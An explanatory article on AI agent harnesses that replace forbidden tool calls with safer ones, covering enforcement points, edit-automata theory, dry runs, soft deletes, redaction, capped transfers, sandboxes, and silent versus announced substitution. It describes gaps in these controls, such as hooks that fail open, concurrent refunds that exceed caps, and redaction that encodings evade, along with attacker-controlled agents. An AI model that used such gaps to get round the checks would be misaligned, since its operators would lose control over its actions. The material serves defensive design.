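# Substituting safer actions for an AI agent's forbidden tool calls

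## What it means to replace a forbidden tool call

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking up a record, sending an email, moving money or running a program. It acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. Whoever deploys the agent may forbid some of these calls, and the simplest way to enforce this is to refuse them. With substitution, the software around the agent instead runs a permitted call in place of the forbidden one, so that a permanent deletion becomes a soft delete (which hides the data but keeps it recoverable) or a large transfer becomes a smaller one. Other common substitutes are redacted outputs, dry runs (which report what a command would do without doing it) and execution in a sandbox (an isolated environment whose changes do not reach the real system).

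A developer who substitutes calls must also decide what to tell the agent. In silent substitution, the agent gets no sign that the executed call differs from the one it requested. In announced substitution, the returned result includes both calls. The main alternative to substitution is denial with feedback, in which the software runs nothing and tells the agent which rule the call broke so that the agent can choose another action.

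### From request to effect

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent to delete her account and refund the $900 she paid last week. The shop's software sends the model her message and a list of the available functions, with the arguments each one takes. The model responds with a structured request, such as `refund(900)`. The software extracts the argument, runs the refund through the payment system, and sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added. The model then calls `delete`, and the cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

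Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for developers who build on Claude, and stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. The model sees a description of each function and the result it returns, but not the code that runs. The agent therefore treats the result as evidence of what happened and plans its next step from it. If the agent requests a $900 refund and the shop's software refunds $500 but returns "refund successful", nothing in the conversation shows that the amount changed. The agent could check the customer's balance, but that takes another tool call through the same software.

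Engineers call this software the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the execution system around a model, which determines things including what input the model receives, which tools it may call and how observations return to it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires a loop of reasoning and action, an interface to tools, active management of the model's context, and at least one control mechanism that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A policy on tool calls is one such mechanism. If the harness checks each refund against a $500 limit, the limit holds whatever the model outputs, whereas the model may not follow the same limit when it is only written in the prompt.

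### Where the check sits

The enforcement point is the place in the harness where that check happens before a call takes effect. *ActGov* (2026), a system for governing agents' actions, puts this point between the model and the tool interface. It intercepts each candidate call and lets it run only if the task's permissions allow it and it violates no security rule.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers enforce their own rules through hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that runs before a tool call can allow the call, deny it, defer it or ask the user to confirm it. The hook can also replace the model's arguments with new ones. Claude Code then applies its permission rules to the new arguments, which is sensible because a replacement can break a rule too. The hook can't change which function is called,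 so it can cut a refund from $900 to $500, but it can turn a deletion into a deactivation only if the deletion function has an argument for that.

A hook that fires after the tool has run can change only the text that the model sees. Anthropic warns that any file writes, commands and network requests have already taken effect by then. Redacting the result can still keep a secret out of the model's context, but it cannot undo a refund. A hook that fires before the call can also fail open. If it times out, the call proceeds by default to the ordinary permission checks, and a developer who wants the timeout to block the call has to configure that.

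The shop's policy lets the agent refund a customer at most $500 in total and forbids it from ever permanently deleting an account. The enforcement point must keep a record of the agent's earlier refunds, because a check that examined one call at a time would allow two refunds of $450 each to the same customer.

Many useful rules depend on what the agent has already done. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents that run shell commands, gives the example of forbidding network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. A rule can't specify the recipient and amount beforehand, because the agent learns them only by reading the transaction history. Their policy engine therefore permits the payment only after the agent has listed the transactions, and only to a sender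 and for an amount that appear in the list. They also tested such policies in the worst case, where an attacker fully controls the agent. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, the policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools.

### Other responses to a forbidden call

Substitution differs from other ways of handling a forbidden call because the harness executes something the agent did not request. When the agent requests the $900 refund, the harness could instead halt, which ends the agent's run, or drop the call and let the run continue. It could refuse, which returns an error to the agent, with or without a reason. It could also ask a human, which suspends the call until somebody approves or rejects it.

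Real systems combine several responses. *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified planning with runtime checks, blocks a call that is unavailable at the current step and returns an error listing the available calls. It aborts the whole run if a tool's outcome violates the conditions set for it. Once the task has reached its final state, it silently drops any further call. None of these is a substitution, though the last resembles silent substitution because the agent isn't told that its call was not carried out.

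### A monitor as an editor

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied such checks as monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. One example records whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stops the program when it tries to send a message. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, meaning policies that, once violated, stay violated whatever happens later in the run. The refund cap is a safety property because once the agent has refunded $501, no further action can make the run compliant.

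Schneider's monitor can only stop the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can also change what the program does. It treats a monitor as a machine that reads the sequence of actions a program tries to perform and outputs the sequence that is actually carried out. A truncation automaton can only cut the sequence short. A suppression automaton can also leave out single actions, and an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all of this, so it can replace a forbidden tool call by combining insertion with suppression. It first outputs the better call while the forbidden one is still next in the input, and then suppresses the forbidden one.

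A small edit automaton for the shop shows the mechanism. Its state holds the total refunded so far and a mark, "ready" or "swapped", which records whether a substitute for the waiting action has already gone out. In the ready state it accepts any refund that keeps the total within $500. For a larger refund it inserts a refund of whatever remains under the cap (if nothing remains, it just suppresses the request), and for `delete` it inserts `deactivate`, the soft delete. In the swapped state it suppresses the waiting action and returns to ready. The agent requests `refund(900)` and then `delete`:

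| Step | Input still waiting | What the automaton does | Output so far | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `refund(900); delete` | inserts `refund(500)` | `refund(500)` | $500, swapped |
| 2 | `refund(900); delete` | suppresses `refund(900)` | `refund(500)` | $500, ready |
| 3 | `delete` | inserts `deactivate` | `refund(500); deactivate` | $500, swapped |
| 4 | `delete` | suppresses `delete` | `refund(500); deactivate` | $500, ready |

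Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the policy. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy, so a compliant input σ must produce an output σ′ equivalent to σ.

The trace above illustrates soundness, since its output contains $500 of refunds and no deletion. An example of transparency is a customer who asks for a $200 refund and a deactivated account and gets exactly that, because the automaton accepts both calls unchanged. Soundness alone would be worth little, because a monitor that outputs nothing is sound. Even together, the two conditions don't constrain what the monitor substitutes for a bad run, so an automaton that answered the $900 request with a one-cent refund would satisfy both.

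### Whether editing adds protection

Whether a monitor can enforce more policies by rewriting actions than by only stopping the program depends on whether it is allowed to wait.

Under the strictest reading of transparency, the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it processes the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that under this reading, if the program might do anything next, all four kinds of automaton enforce exactly the safety properties, so editing gains nothing over truncation. If the monitor may hold actions back, however, an edit automaton can enforce any property on finite runs by suppressing actions until the sequence so far complies and then releasing them. In their example, a customer at a market takes apples and has to pay for them. The automaton holds back the taking until the customer pays, then outputs both actions together.

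A tool-using agent's monitor seldom has that freedom, because the model needs the result of one call before it can plan the next. Ligatti and colleagues say the strict reading is usually the right one for interactive programs that wait for a return value in this way. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies this to agents, using a policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton enforces the policy by storing each payment until the confirmation comes. A gate can't do this if it has to rule on each call before it executes and cannot take an executed call back. It must allow or block the first payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow.

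Letting the gate substitute calls does not solve the problem. If the replacement means something different from the payment, the gate has altered a run that might have turned out compliant, which breaks transparency. If it means the same, the original problem remains. The same work proves that, in general, adding substitution to this kind of gate does not change which policies it can enforce, though it leaves the gate at least as useful as before. Schneider had remarked in a footnote that substituting an acceptable step for an unacceptable one was "not materially different" from terminating the program, and for agents that seems to have been right as far as protection goes. The shop can keep its refunds under $500 just as well by blocking the call. But a substitute can also put $500 in the customer's account, and the case for substitution has to rest on benefits like that.

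### What the monitor controls

All of this assumes that the monitor can block the forbidden action and perform its substitute. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, drop that assumption and sort actions by what the monitor can do with them. The monitor can both block and insert controllable actions, only block suppressible ones, only insert insertable ones, and only watch observable ones.

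To substitute one tool call for another, a harness must be able to block the requested call and make the replacement call. The shop's harness holds the credentials for the payment system and the account database, so it can make both replacements in the trace. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes a case where the monitor cannot perform the replacement. Two parties have agreed to exchange signed documents and one has signed, but the monitor cannot supply the missing signature because it does not have the other party's private key. The shop's harness would have the same problem if refunds above $500 required a manager's digital signature.

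Khoury and Hallé class email as suppressible, and a harness can block a message. But they also quote a later paper by Ligatti and colleagues, which points out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide whether to undo the sending. The reply has to come from someone outside, who never got the message.

A harness can observe some calls but cannot replace them. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and a developer's application usually learns of such a call after it has finished. Other actions happen inside a permitted call. A harness that approves "run this Python script" also approves every network request the script makes, without seeing any of them. *Tether* first runs each proposed action in a throwaway sandbox and applies the policy to the system calls it observes there, so it can check those requests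 before the action runs for real. Khoury and Hallé provide a formal justification for this effort. They show that giving a monitor more power over an action never shrinks the set of policies it can enforce, and that a monitor that can only watch can enforce a single policy, the one that permits everything.

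## Five common substitutes and what each one changes

A harness can replace a forbidden call with almost any permitted one if it controls both, but the agent's next call has to work with the state the replacement leaves. Five common substitutes are dry runs, soft deletes, redaction, smaller transfers and sandboxes, all of which come from ordinary software engineering. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety and security, lists spending caps, dry runs and staged execution among the layers of protection that developers now put around agents. Each substitute can cause different problems for the steps that follow it.

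### Dry run

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, stores a description of everything that should be running. An agent can change that description with the command-line client kubectl, for instance by running `kubectl apply -f shop.yaml`. To substitute a dry run, the harness adds `--dry-run=server` to the command. According to the feature's design document, *KEP-576* (2018), the server then validates the request, merges the changes and lets controllers modify the object as usual, but doesn't save it. The server returns the finished object with a normal status code.

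The designers wanted this response to be as close as possible to a real one. It differs mainly in leaving a few fields blank, such as the object's unique identifier and any name the server would have generated, because a real run would produce different values. An agent that needs the generated name for its next call therefore won't have it.

The next step can fail even if the agent chose the name itself. If it creates an object called `orders-db` in a dry run and then tries to update it, the server returns `NotFound`. Both responses are correct, but they seem contradictory to an agent that mistook the dry run for a real creation. Repeating the creation doesn't expose the problem, because the dry run succeeds every time, whereas a second real creation would return `AlreadyExists`.

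Whether the agent notices earlier depends on how the tool labels the result. The documentation of Harness, a deployment company, shows a kubectl dry-run log in which each resource is marked "(dry run)", or "(server dry run)" if the server processed the request. An agent that calls the Kubernetes server directly gets the object without such a label.

Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual servers, reports a successful dry run as an error. If the agent asks for a new server and the harness sets the `DryRun` parameter, EC2 returns the error code `DryRunOperation`. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* says the code means that the user has the required permissions and "the request would have succeeded". An agent is unlikely to mistake this for a running server, but it may take the error for a failure and try again, or look for another way to get the server.

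EC2's dry run also tests less than the Kubernetes version. It only checks permissions, without making the request, according to the reference text reproduced in Transposit's *AWS EC2*. Kubernetes also tests the content of the request. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) introduced a command that compares the live object with the dry-run object and prints the differences. Those differences are probably the most useful result a harness could return to an agent whose change it has held back.

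Not every tool can do a dry run safely. Kubernetes lets companies plug in their own checks, called webhooks, and a webhook may write to another system whenever the server calls it. Under *KEP-576*, the server therefore rejects any dry run that would reach a webhook that doesn't declare support for dry runs. A harness has the same problem with any tool without a built-in dry-run option, because it can't add one from outside.

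### Soft delete

Amazon's storage service S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, and a bucket with versioning switched on keeps the old versions of each file. A request such as `DELETE report.pdf?versionId=7` permanently removes one version. The harness can remove the version number and run `DELETE report.pdf` instead. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, S3 then keeps every existing version and adds a delete marker, an empty placeholder that becomes the file's current version.

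The file looks gone to the agent because reading it returns a 404 (Not Found) error and ordinary listings leave it out. The only sign of the delete marker in the response is the header `x-amz-delete-marker: true`, which the agent never sees if its tool passes on just the error message. AWS's *Managing delete markers* describes how to restore the file by deleting the marker.

This substitute can have a larger effect than the requested call. If version 7 is an old draft, the requested call would have deleted it and left the current report in place. The substitute keeps the draft but hides the current report from everyone who tries to open it. A harness should use this substitute only when the requested call would delete the current version.

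The data also keeps costing money. In *What happens if I delete a versioned object in S3?*, written for the hosting company Serverspace, elena (2025) points out that customers pay for every version until they explicitly delete it. An agent asked to cut a storage bill could soft-delete thousands of files and no longer see them in the listing, yet save nothing.

In Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and encryption keys, the main effect that remains after a deletion is that the vault's name stays reserved. According to Microsoft, a deleted vault remains recoverable for 7 to 90 days (90 by default), and nobody can create a vault with the same name in the same location during that time. If an agent deletes a vault to rebuild it under the same name, the deletion will succeed but the creation will fail. Rukmini (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, adds that the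 name stays reserved even after the customer deletes the whole subscription, and that customers cannot predict exactly when Azure will release it. S3 doesn't have this problem because a new upload under the old name becomes the latest version.

Recovery can also be incomplete. Microsoft warns that restoring a vault does not restore its event subscriptions or the role assignments that gave people access to it, so somebody has to recreate them.

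Unless someone recovers the vault, Azure permanently deletes it when the 90-day retention period ends. A harness that replaces permanent deletion with this kind of soft delete therefore only postpones the forbidden outcome, unless somebody notices in time. The shop's `deactivate` could avoid this by keeping accounts indefinitely, but that creates a problem if the customer has a legal right to have her data erased.

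Repeating a soft delete does no further harm to the data, but it can make the deletion harder to undo. Tencent Cloud's storage service uses the same design as S3, and according to its documentation, a second deletion removes nothing and adds another marker. If an agent has retried the deletion three times, the file stays hidden until every marker is removed, not just the latest.

### Redaction

Redaction usually leaves the call unchanged and edits what it returns. When the shop's agent requests `get_customer(812)`, the harness runs the call and removes the card number from the returned record before the model sees it, without changing the database.

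The protection has to act before the agent reads a secret because, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent cannot "unread" it. They studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 17% involved leaked secrets.

The harness can remove the card number, mask it as `****`, or replace it with a token such as `card_91`, which the harness exchanges for the real number when a later call needs it. If the harness removes the number, the agent may conclude that the customer has no card on file and ask her for one. A mask avoids this by showing that a value exists, but software will store the mask like any other text.

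Suppose the customer has moved house. The agent reads her record, changes the address and sends the whole record back with `update_customer`, including `"card": "****"`. This overwrites the stored card number with four asterisks. The update returns a success message, and nobody finds out until the next payment fails.

OpenClaw is an agent that keeps its credentials in a configuration file. OpenClaw's *security(cli): redact sensitive values in config get output* makes a request to read the access token return `__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__` instead of the token. A related change, OpenClaw's *security* patch for its gateway, pairs the function that redacts the configuration with `restoreRedactedValues`, so the harness can replace a placeholder in an edited configuration with the stored value.

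That repair works only where the harness has a record of which value belongs. If the agent copies the placeholder into a new file, or sends it to another service as a password, there is no original to restore. If the placeholder is distinctive, the enforcement point can at least search later calls for it and block any that contain it. Asterisks, or the last four digits of a card, are harder to catch because they can occur in legitimate text.

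A token solves more of the problem because the agent can keep working with it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a check that replaces a sensitive identifier in a tool call with a token, so the tool receives only a reference. The shop's agent could request a refund to `card_91` without learning the card number. But every tool that receives the token needs some way to resolve it, and a script that checks whether a card number is valid would reject `card_91`. An attacker who takes control of the agent can't read the card number but may still be able to charge the card, so the harness has to apply its limits to calls that use tokens.

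All of this depends on the harness recognising the secret. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) points out that filters for literal secrets are fragile once an agent has summarised or encoded the text. For example, a filter that matches the format of an access key will miss the same key in another encoding.

### Smaller transfer

When the agent requests `refund(900)` and the harness runs `refund(500)`, the shop still owes the customer $400. The agent can see the shortfall only if the payment tool returns the amount refunded along with the status.

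Half a refund is worth something to the customer, but half a payment can be worth less than half of a full one. A landlord who receives $500 of a $900 rent may still charge a late fee, and a deposit below the required minimum may not secure the booking. Splitting a payment also multiplies any fixed fees. If a bank charges $15 for each international transfer, an agent that sends the money in two parts pays $30.

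Repeated calls are the more serious weakness. An agent that sees $400 outstanding will reasonably request another refund, and the shop stays within its limit only because its edit automaton keeps a running total. *What Can Be Enforced?* treats such rules as keyed counters, where the key identifies whose total is being counted, and shows that capping the counters makes it possible to analyse a useful class of these rules. Choosing the key is a policy decision. For example, a total kept per conversation resets to zero when the customer opens a new chat.

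Even with a correct running total, two calls that arrive together can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is $500 and two agents each request a $300 refund for the same customer. The harness checks both requests against a total of zero, and $600 goes out. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime that limits agents' use of computing resources, distinguishes a preflight check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which records the most a call could use before it goes out and replaces that with the actual amount afterwards. If the harness did this for refunds, the first agent's reservation would leave only $200 for the second. The harness releases the reservation if it can establish that the call never started, and counts the full amount if the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement.

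Some evidence supports checking the budget before spending. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets for model usage. It also tests a remedy that estimates the cost of each request from its length before sending it, and the agents never exceeded the budget in 90 runs. These budgets cover computing rather than payments to customers, but the accounting problem is the same.

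A harness that changes a call's arguments also has to handle retries. Many services let a caller attach a unique key to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. EC2 returns an `IdempotentParameterMismatch` error if the same key arrives with a different request. Suppose the harness cuts a refund from $900 to $500, sends it with such a key, and loses the connection before the response arrives. The agent then retries its $900 request. If the harness reuses the key but recalculates the amount from the updated total, a payment service with EC2's rule will reject the call as a mismatch. If the harness issues a new key, it risks paying twice. It has to store the executed call alongside the requested one and resend the same $500 request with the same key.

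### Sandboxed execution

A sandbox runs the command the agent requested, but on a copy. YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, works through the hooks described earlier. When the agent requests `./cleanup.sh`, the hook runs `yolo run -- ./cleanup.sh` instead, and every change the script makes goes to a staging area. The agent then reads the staged version, so it can build on its earlier steps, which a dry run doesn't allow. The real files change only when the user commits the work, which the agent has no permission to do.

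YoloFS stages changes without making a full copy of the files. It keeps a map that links each path to a staged file, an original file or nothing. Deleting a file marks its path as empty and leaves the original in place. A journal records each change, so the agent can return to the state before any given command. After each command, the agent also sees which files that command created, modified or deleted.

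Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter or a build script, secretly destroyed files. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask the user in one task and let the damage happen in the other ten. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the files in eight tasks, but accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for ordinary deployment. The user could still reject those changes, because they had not reached the real files. But the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a user reviewing thousands of changed files might well miss the same deletion.

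On 112 routine file tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% against 98%) and needed the user's attention less than half as often. Judging by other systems, staging can also be fast. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent a workspace that uses storage only for the files the agent modifies, and creates a workspace for 1,000 files in about six milliseconds on Apple's filesystem.

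The state left behind depends on what happens to the captured changes at the end. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for code that agents run, lets the operator commit the changes, discard them or keep them for later. Discarding them erases everything the agent did, including work it may already have reported as finished. If the operator commits them later, the real files may have changed in the meantime.

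#### Stale reads and merge conflicts

*CoAgent* (2026), which deals with several agents working at once, gives an example of a stale read. One agent is repairing a service running a faulty software image. Before the repair is complete, a second agent reads the name of the faulty image and uses that image to create a test copy of the service. The repair then succeeds, but the test copy still runs the faulty image. Sandboxes that copy the files at the start make this more likely, because the agent inside keeps reading old data while it works.

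If two agents have edited separate copies of the same files, someone has to merge the results. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed the merging of 747 pairs of agents' pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a shared codebase. Text conflicts arose in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. These figures leave out conflicts that comparing text can't detect. *CoAgent* notes that a merge can succeed line by line and still produce code that doesn't compile.

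Some designs try to avoid merging. In *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), the system keeps the first branch to commit and invalidates the others. That suits an agent trying several fixes for one bug, but it would throw away useful work if the branches held different tasks. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) puts all agents in one shared workspace. It rejects an agent's write if a file that agent has read has since changed, and lets the agent try again with the current contents.

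#### Effects outside the sandbox

Copies work for files because the harness can control who sees them, but an email is useful only if it reaches someone else's computer. *TClone* (2026), which copies live desktop environments for agents, does not try to commit or roll back emails and online payments. It suggests restricting the network, delaying such actions or asking for approval.

Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, builds the delay into the harness and treats each task as one transaction. It writes file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent can read later in the task, and holds emails, messages and requests to outside services in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole, including which results went into which message. It then either commits the file changes and releases everything in the outbox, or discards both.

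Checking the whole task can catch problems that no single call reveals. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads a log that contains an access key, summarises it, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step looks harmless. They tested Cordon on 45 workflows with risks of this kind, all of which violated the policy when run without protection. Defences modelled on existing products prevented 14 of the violations, and Cordon prevented all of them. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because they designed the workflows around the sort of risk that Cordon addresses and compared it with imitations of other defences.

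The paper also compares ways of undoing a failed step. Git, a version-control tool, restored tracked files but left a median of 73 other differences, and none of the 15 test runs could continue correctly afterwards. When a command that removes untracked files was added, 12 of 15 runs continued correctly, and the other three failed because file permissions had changed. With Cordon, all 15 runs continued.

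The outbox delays tasks that depend on a reply. An agent that has to ask a supplier for a price can't finish its task until somebody releases the question. Cordon can't take back a message once it has released it. It can only record what was sent and support whatever repair is possible.

#### Rolling back after the fact

If delaying an action isn't practical, the harness can let it happen and try to reverse it later. *GoEX* (2024), an early proposal for this, has people judge the outcome of an agent's actions afterwards and lets them undo an action if the service allows it. Where the service doesn't, GoEX limits the possible damage. It gives Gmail as a difficult case, because the runtime lacks the access it would need to undo everything.

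Later systems reverse actions by compensation, which means running a second action that cancels the first, such as a refund after a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for every step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent. Tallam proposes that the policy classify each action beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and require explicit permission for the last group.

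Restoring an agent to an earlier point can create new errors. Suppose the shop's agent pays a refund, the harness crashes, and the agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment. The agent has no record of the refund and pays it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several systems from 2026 demonstrate this problem, and that the remedy is to record which external effects have already happened. Cordon keeps such a record, and after a crash it won't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

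### The five compared

*POLAR* takes its definition of reversibility from classical planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. Reversibility probably matters more than the other two properties in the table because, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues, each irreversible action permanently reduces the outcomes an agent can reach. The middle column describes what the agent can tell from the tool's response when the harness adds no notice.

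| Substitute | Reversible? | Visible in the result? | Safe to repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Nothing to reverse | Yes in EC2 and in labelled kubectl output; barely in a direct response from the Kubernetes server | Yes, if the tool fully supports dry runs |
| Soft delete | Until the retention period ends or someone purges the data; recovery may be partial | Hardly; the data looks deleted | Yes for the data, though extra markers complicate the undo |
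| Redaction | Yes, until the agent writes a mask over the real value | A mask is visible; a missing field isn't; a token may pass for a real value | Reading is safe; writing back a masked record isn't |
| Smaller transfer | Only through a payment in the other direction, which may fail | Only if the tool returns the amount | Only with a running total and a stable key for retries |
| Sandboxed execution | Yes until the commit; a sent email can't be recalled | No, unless the tool also lists staged changes | Yes for files if each run starts from the same snapshot; outside actions need a record of what went out |

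## The case for replacing the call without telling the agent

Suppose a coding agent keeps its temporary files in `/tmp`, but the company that runs it allows them only in `/tmp/sandbox`. If the harness refuses a command that breaks this rule, the model needs at least one extra call to read the error and issue a corrected command. It needs more if it misreads the error or breaks the rule again later in a long task. With silent substitution, the harness corrects the path and runs the command, and the agent goes on to its next step.

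The agent also doesn't need to understand the policy. A company may have hundreds of rules, and some may be confidential or hard to put into words. If the harness applies them silently, the company can change a rule without rewriting any prompts, and the rule works just as well with a cheap model that follows instructions poorly. Agents and scripts that predate the rule keep working, because every call still returns an ordinary result in the expected format. Silent replacement may also keep useful information from an attacker who has taken control of the agent.

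Telling the agent about the replacement also has risks. Anthropic warns that if a hook adds text phrased like a system command, the text can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as information about the task.

A harness can replace a call without telling the agent and still log the original call and its replacement for the company and show the change to the user. The strongest version of this position is therefore only that the agent can do its job without knowing about the change.

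### Tallam's Modify step

Tallam's architecture, which includes the token check described earlier, provides a formal version of silent substitution. Its policy engine can allow a proposed action, pause the agent, escalate the decision to a higher authority, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back to an earlier state.

Modify takes the current execution state σ, the proposed action a, and a rewriting function r that turns a into a′. Execution then continues from σ with a′ in place of a. The agent gets the modified version back "as if it had been the original" and reasons from a′ afterward. In the token check, both the agent and the tool therefore work with the token instead of the sensitive identifier from then on. Modify can also rewrite a plan, a search query or a tool's response.

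If the shop's harness runs `refund(500)` but leaves `refund(900)` in the conversation, the agent has a false record of what ran. Taken literally, Tallam's definition would instead have the conversation show `refund(500)` as the agent's own request. The agent would then know the right amount and be wrong only about what it had requested. That error is probably less harmful, since the agent's next steps depend mainly on what ran. But the agent might also think it had requested $500 by mistake and request the missing $400.

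Every decision in this architecture also produces a tamper-evident record, so the company can find changes that the agent didn't notice. Tallam built the core of the policy engine and found that each decision takes a few millionths of a second, which is negligible next to the time a model needs to respond to a refusal. But Tallam did not test the Modify step on live agents and leaves testing the full system on an agent benchmark to future work. The paper therefore provides a precise design but no evidence that agents finish more tasks when the harness silently rewrites their actions.

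### How current products allow it

Developers can already do this with several commercial products. Claude Code's hooks, for example, return new arguments in a field called `updatedInput`. These replace all the original arguments, so a hook that returns only a new refund amount drops the order number.

By default, the model gets no explanation when a hook changes its call. A hook can give a reason for its decision, but if it allows the call, Claude Code writes the reason only to a debug log. Developers can use a separate, optional field, `additionalContext`, to give the model information alongside the result. If the hook asks the user to confirm the call, the user sees the modified arguments, so a developer can inform the user of a change without informing the agent.

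The Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents on the same harness, lets an application change a call before approving it. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* told developers, "Claude sees the result but isn't told you changed anything." The guide recommends this option for cleaning up parameters, adding constraints and limiting access. Anthropic still offered the option in November.

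The guide's example changes `/tmp` to `/tmp/sandbox` by replacing text in the command, which is harder to do reliably than it looks. The TypeScript version replaces only the first match, so `cp /tmp/a /tmp/b` would still write its copy outside the sandbox. The Python version replaces every match, even in paths that are already correct, so `/tmp/sandbox/a` becomes `/tmp/sandbox/sandbox/a`.

The tool's result may also reveal the change to the model. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* includes an example hook that adds `/sandbox` to the start of the path whenever the agent writes a file. The result contains the new path, so the model can detect that the file went somewhere else. If it uses that path for its next write, the hook adds the prefix again. The hook doesn't change the paths for reads, so an agent that looks for its new file at the path it originally chose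 won't find it. To keep a redirection silent, a harness has to apply it consistently to every tool that handles files and translate the paths in the results.

Claude Code sometimes tells the model that a hook changed its call. In auto mode, a classifier reviews calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If a hook then changes the arguments without deciding whether to allow the call, Claude Code may deny it because the classifier reviewed a different call. In some types of session, the denial includes the words "a hook changed this call's input after auto mode reviewed it". Claude can then issue the changed call itself, and the classifier reviews that version. If Claude repeats the changed arguments exactly, Claude Code ignores any further changes the hook makes, so the call that runs is the one the classifier reviewed. In these sessions, hooks that run as ordinary scripts can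 usually change shell commands and file edits without causing such a denial.

GitHub's Copilot SDK, a similar toolkit in public preview, has a field called `modifiedArgs` for the same purpose. GitHub's *Pre-tool use hook* doesn't specify whether the model learns of the change, though it describes an optional field for adding context to the conversation. In its example, a hook adds a time limit to any shell command that lacks one. An example from Snowflake, a data company with its own SDK for coding agents, puts `timeout 30` in front of every shell command.

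These two similar examples could affect the agent quite differently. GitHub's hook keeps any time limit the agent has set, so an agent that expects a build to take ten minutes can allow for it. Snowflake's would stop the same build after 30 seconds. The agent would see a failure without knowing that the harness had caused it, and might look for a fault in the code.

### An earlier case: false data for phone apps

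Silent substitution is older than AI agents. In 2011, Android users had to grant every permission an app required or do without the app. Hornyack, Han and colleagues presented an alternative called AppFence in *These Aren’t the Droids You’re Looking For*. It let users install the app and gave the app false or empty data in place of whatever they wanted to keep private.

AppFence gave an empty list to apps that requested the user's contacts, and fixed coordinates to apps that requested the phone's location. The device ID needed more care because apps use it to recognise a returning user. AppFence computed a substitute from the real ID, the app's name and a secret value, and formatted it as 15 digits like a real one. Each app always saw the same ID, but advertisers could not use it to link the user's activity across apps. The apps needed no changes because AppFence made the substitutions in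 the parts of Android that supply the data, and apps could not tamper with those parts.

AppFence had a second control for apps that needed the real data. It let the app read the data but blocked any message that would send that data off the phone.

Hornyack and colleagues studied 110 popular apps, favouring those that requested many permissions, and tested 50 of them. They used scripts to run each app's main functions with and without AppFence's controls, then compared the screenshots. When AppFence replaced all 12 types of sensitive data, 28 of the 50 apps (56%) worked without side effects, 14 lost a secondary function, and eight crashed or could no longer do their main job. Combining substitution with blocking raised the share without side effects to 66%. The other 34% had features that users wanted but that required sending private data off the phone, so neither control could preserve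 both the feature and the user's privacy.

Substitution worked best for data that the user rarely sees. False device IDs broke none of the 43 apps that requested the ID, although six games could no longer combine a player's scores across apps. Blocking messages that contained the real ID broke eight or nine of the same apps, partly because many apps send data when they start and wait for a reply before continuing. Substitution did worse with contacts, where an empty list caused side effects in four of 14 apps, compared with two for blocking, because users had no contacts to search.

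The experiment also roughly tests whether hiding the intervention helps. When AppFence blocked a message, it could either pretend to have sent it or imitate a lost connection. Across all destinations, 16 of the 50 apps worked without side effects in either case. When AppFence blocked all traffic to advertising and analytics servers, pretending broke two apps, while imitating a lost connection broke five. Some apps that got no error waited indefinitely for a reply, while others that got one acted as if the whole network was down. The false device IDs therefore probably succeeded more because they gave the apps a usable value than because they hid the intervention.

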